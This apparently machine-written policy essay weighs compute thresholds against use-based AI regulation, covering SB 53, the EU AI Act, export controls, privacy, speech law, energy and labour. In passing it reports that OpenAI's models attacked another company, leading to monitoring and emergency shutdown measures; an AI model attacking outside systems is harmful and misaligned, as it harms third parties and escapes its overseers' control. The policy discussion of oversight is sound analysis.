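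In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

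These proposals regulate what happens during training without limiting how much of it a company does. OpenAI's internal policies make a similar distinction. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws such as the EU AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds, but the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, does not depend on them. OpenAI evidently finds FLOP more useful for working out which laws apply to it than for deciding what precautions a model needs.

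### A hiring tool and an internal model

Two examples show what each approach covers. In the first, a software firm uses 10^21 FLOP to train a small model that ranks job applicants. A single H100 at 50% utilisation could do this in about 23 days, at a cost of about $1,100 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. The model is biased. When 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, it recommends 300 of the men and 180 of the women.

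American discrimination law can deal with this without any information about the model. Federal guidelines from 1978 compare the two selection rates:

18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may then have to show that its method is job-related and necessary. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases, but applicants can still sue. New York City also requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The EU AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, although the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for them until December 2027.

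This model falls far below every compute threshold in force. Its training used a ten-thousandth of the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundred-thousandth of that set by California's. Even the strict treaty proposed by MIRI would not require supervision of its training. A threshold low enough to cover the model would also cover anyone who rented one chip for a month, and a regulator could not learn from the developer's FLOP count how the model treats women.

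In the second example, a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP (SB 53 applies only above 10^26) and lets only its own researchers use it. The compute costs about $112 million at the same price. The researchers use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the model makes no decisions about applicants, patients or borrowers.

SB 53 requires this company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, according to the bill text that the law firm Sidley reproduces, so neither the public nor a rival would learn from them that the model was dangerous.

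The result changes if the company has only $100 million in revenue. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers who meet only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report, and only when they release a model. A start-up that did not release an identical model would have to send the state incident reports and do little else.

| Law | Hiring tool, 10^21 FLOP | Internal model, just over 10^26 FLOP |
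| --- | --- | --- |
| US discrimination law | Yes | Only if the company uses it for decisions such as hiring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if the company uses it for a high-risk purpose |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | No | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, but with few duties if revenue is $500 million or less |
| Council of Europe Convention, once in force | Yes, though states choose the measures for private employers | Probably not while it counts as research |
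| US chip export controls | Only if someone exports listed chips to build it | Only if someone exports listed chips to build it |

If the internal model hacked another company, the victim could also sue. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. Heim and Koessler want to keep compute out of liability law. The size of the training run could reasonably be one piece of evidence, but the developer's own test results would be much better evidence of what it should have foreseen.

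The two approaches barely overlap in these cases, so a country that chose only one would miss either the biased tool or the internal model. They overlap more when a firm builds a hiring tool on someone else's frontier model. The AI Act then requires the model's developer to give the firm technical information, which the firm can use to test for bias. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, model hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

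Rules on developing AI models and rules on using them compete for political attention and staff, and a legislature might trade one for the other. The draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states from enforcing laws about model development for three years, but states could presumably have kept their laws on hiring tools. California would then still have protected job applicants but lost most of its information about developers' internal models.

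### Can governments control this layer?

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the best-known argument for regulating compute. They argued that it has four advantages for a regulator over the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable: a government can stop someone from having it, because a chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, while anyone can copy a dataset or read about an algorithm. It is quantifiable. The fourth advantage is that only a small number of firms make the most advanced chips.

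*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that compute is essential for training, and that regulators can estimate the amount before training and verify it afterwards. Developers can replace one dataset with another, but they can't train a large model without a lot of compute.

The usual objection to regulating chips is that they are general-purpose. A cluster of H100s can design proteins, forecast the weather or train a model for cyberattacks, and a government that withholds the chips prevents all three. The American rule on remote access exempts recommender systems, which is a rare attempt to distinguish between uses, but the exemption is hard to check.

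This objection is more serious for export controls than for thresholds. Export controls can deprive a hospital of valuable chips even if its research is harmless. A reporting rule for training runs above 10^26 FLOP does not affect the hospital, because almost nobody uses that much computation on a single model for any purpose other than training.

The four properties also apply more to large clusters than to individual chips. One H100 in an office is hard to find, and a finished model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Once a developer has published it, a government can no longer keep anyone from getting it. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models have made hardware controls partly obsolete, and Gomes, who concludes that restricting open models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

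For released models, a regulator would have to look at inference. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But that rating assumes the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a capable government. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

Belfield says his case for regulating compute would weaken if more training compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers found ways to spread a training run over many sites. Better algorithms have already weakened the case somewhat, but it still holds for the few companies at the frontier, which can't hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city.

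### Few companies, or the same few companies?

Belfield expects compute-based rules to place a light burden on the industry because only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year. Compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. Universities and most start-ups would have no obligations under the rules.

Critics reply that a cost which OpenAI or Google barely notices could stop a new competitor. The size of this effect depends on where the threshold is. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost a developer $5 million a year regardless of the size of its model. At $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, the comparison with the cost of compute is:

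| Training run | Cost of compute | Compliance as a share of that cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | 4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $11.2 million | 45% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.12 million | 446% |

The objection is therefore weak against California's threshold and much stronger against the EU's, although the EU lets smaller providers comply in simpler ways. A fixed cost of this kind that applied from 10^24 FLOP would probably end commercial training by small firms.

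Other costs grow with the size of the run. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring a whole run of 10^26 FLOP this way would cost about $22 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that this will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. But a start-up with a run a tenth as large would pay a tenth as much, so a legal requirement to monitor would not favour big companies the way a fixed fee does. The requirement would hurt start-ups most if they had to build the software themselves, which a government could prevent by publishing a free version.

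Companies that ask for regulation may want to keep competitors out, though OpenAI's history doesn't fit this suspicion very well. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, according to Mission Local, and changed their position only after their own models had attacked another company. A licence would deserve more suspicion than a reporting duty, because established companies will spend money to influence an official who can refuse permission.

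Regulating models by size could also restrict open research. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can test the model beforehand, but it can't monitor strangers' copies or shut them down. A law that required developers to do so for every large model would in effect ban open publication at that size. Academics would then lose models they can take apart and study, even though the law didn't apply to them. Legislators can avoid this by limiting duties after release to copies the developer controls. Nobody would then have to monitor the other copies or shut them down, so the tests before publication would have to be good.

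### Privacy, remote shutdown and American law

A know-your-customer rule for cloud companies would give the government information about customers who have done nothing wrong. How much the government would learn depends on what the provider reports. A company's name and chip-hours reveal roughly how much the company is spending on AI, which may be a trade secret but is hardly personal. Belfield mentions a narrower check, in which an auditor sends challenges to random chips and learns only whether each one is busy.

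Supervising large training runs is far less intrusive than monitoring how people use models, because a regulator can count a company's chips without reading anyone's conversations. Those conversations may concern an illness or a divorce, and Ansari notes that this makes privacy a bigger obstacle to monitoring use. The US Supreme Court upheld similar rules for banks in 1974, under a law that made them keep customer records and report large cash transactions.

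Chips that a government could disable remotely are harder to justify. An attacker who found the mechanism could shut down thousands of chips at once, including those that hospitals or power companies relied on. Foreign buyers would have to trust the United States not to use the mechanism in a trade dispute.

In an emergency, a regulator can usually have the operator stop an AI job. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. California's proposed shutdown power could work through systems like this. The state would need to disable the hardware itself only if the operator refused or had lost control of the machines. If the operator refused, the state could also cut off the building's power.

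The free speech objection is specific to the United States. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code could be protected speech and that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer could make the same argument against a licence to publish a model's parameters, but it would be harder to win because people don't read billions of parameters to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

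A developer could challenge a cap on compute as a restriction on speech, even though the cap restricts machines and not words. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A developer could argue that it needs compute to speak, as newspapers need ink and paper. The government would answer that a cap aims to prevent physical harm and applies regardless of what the model outputs. That answer seems strong if the rule is tied to demonstrated dangers, but weaker if officials could choose which companies received an exemption.

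Laws that make companies publish information can also be challenged in court. In 2024, an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The safety frameworks required by SB 53 are less vulnerable because they describe a company's tests and security measures, but a developer could object that the law forces it to state opinions about speculative risks. A requirement to report FLOP totals confidentially would be the easiest to defend, since the totals are plain facts.

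Another objection is that the executive branch may need clearer authority from Congress to regulate compute. President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and recent Supreme Court decisions make such uses of old laws riskier. The court held in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic importance, and in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. These decisions are a good reason to regulate compute by statute, but they don't show that Congress lacks the power to do so. If the chip provisions in the defence bill become law, this objection will largely cease to apply to exports but will still apply to domestic training.

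### Unequal access between countries

Export controls can preserve an existing gap in computing power, because they restrict countries that have few chips and leave the leading country free to buy more. The abandoned diffusion rule would have given most countries a standard allocation of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with no such limit for 18 favoured allies. Running all of its allocated chips at 40% of peak speed, a country would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 290 days to repeat Grok 4's training run. A national laboratory could have built respectable models but would have fallen further behind each year.

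The opposing argument is that wide access to large clusters would make any later agreement harder. Today, a few governments have authority over most frontier developers. If thirty countries each had a cluster that could train a dangerous model, a limit would need the consent of all thirty. The technology would also be easier to steal, because a thief would only need to breach the least secure data centre.

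Belfield's plan to reserve the best chips for countries that accept safeguards is meant to address both concerns, because the agency that checked the safeguards would also promote research and share the benefits. The nuclear treaty similarly promised peaceful technology to states that gave up weapons. Many of those states have since complained that the nuclear powers kept their promises poorly.

A country could instead rent access to finished models, which would give its hospitals and schools most of the benefit without a frontier cluster. But in June 2026, the American government blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. A government that relied on either model would have suddenly lost access, with no treaty to invoke. Access is worth much less to a poor country if the supplier can withdraw it at will.

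Fairness is a stronger objection to export controls than to a cap that applies to everyone. A worldwide limit of 10^25 FLOP would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies, and few other countries have a developer close to that limit. But it would also preserve those companies' advantage if they could keep the larger models they had already trained, as the MIRI draft allows. Poorer countries would have good reason to ask for access to those models as a condition of signing.

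### Energy, minerals, labour and market power

The case for environmental duties doesn't depend on whether compute predicts danger. An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, so the two examples above would use roughly the following amounts of electricity in training, before cooling:

10^21 FLOP: 560 chip-hours × 1.25 kW ≈ 700 kWh
10^26 FLOP: 56 million chip-hours × 1.25 kW ≈ 70 million kWh

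The first is less electricity than an average American home uses in a month, and the second would supply about 6,500 homes for a year. FLOP is a much better measure of electricity use than of risk, because each operation on a given chip uses about the same energy, while a better algorithm can make a model more dangerous without raising its FLOP count. An environmental rule should also count inference, since a popular model can use more electricity answering questions than it did in training.

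The best objection to AI-specific environmental rules is that general environmental law can do the same job. A kilowatt-hour causes the same emissions in a data centre as in a steelworks, so a carbon price or a limit on power stations would treat both alike. That seems right for limits and taxes, but not for disclosure, because customers and planners can't get energy figures for a particular model unless its developer provides them. The EU AI Act already requires developers to record energy use for the regulator, so publishing the figure would take little extra work.

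EU laws on minerals and forced labour can also affect AI hardware without mentioning AI. Chips contain tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and armed groups have financed themselves by mining all four. The EU requires importers of these minerals and metals to check where they came from, but the rule does not cover imports of finished servers. From December 2027, a separate EU regulation will ban products made with forced labour, which could include chips.

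The people who label training data are easier to overlook. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor. A general labour law in Kenya could address their pay. Requiring the developer to check its contractors would still work if the contractor moved to another country, because the developer can't easily avoid the law where it sells its model.

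Market power is the most awkward of these subjects for supporters of compute governance. The small number of chipmakers and cloud companies helps make compute easy to supervise, but it also worries competition authorities. If a government created ten rivals to Nvidia, it would have ten more companies to inspect. Regulators can reduce this conflict by targeting companies' conduct. For instance, they could forbid a cloud company from giving its own AI models priority over a competitor's when chips are short. That would protect smaller developers without adding chipmakers to supervise.

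### Should a human-rights treaty cover hardware?

Some of these duties could in theory go into the Council of Europe's AI Convention, which is not yet in force but is meant to cover activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle. The objection is that adding them would make a human-rights treaty lose its focus or exceed the Council's mandate.

The objection is strong for chips and military computing. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, and export controls exist largely for defence reasons. The Council's staff have experience with courts, prisons and privacy, but not with measuring processor performance. Taiwan, South Korea and China have not signed the Convention, so a duty about chip production would not cover most chip factories.

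The argument against regulating hardware is much weaker for the environment and labour. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights, part of the Council of Europe, ruled that Switzerland had violated its residents' rights by doing too little about climate change. If inadequate climate policy can breach human rights, a treaty body can legitimately ask about a data centre's pollution. The European Convention on Human Rights has included a ban on forced labour since it was signed in 1950.

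Even where the mandate allows it, adding such duties now would be risky. The Convention took years to negotiate and has one ratification, and governments that accepted a general text might not accept a specific one. A separate protocol would avoid this risk, because each state could join the Convention and decide about the protocol later. Governments did this for climate change, adopting a general convention in 1992 and numerical limits in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.
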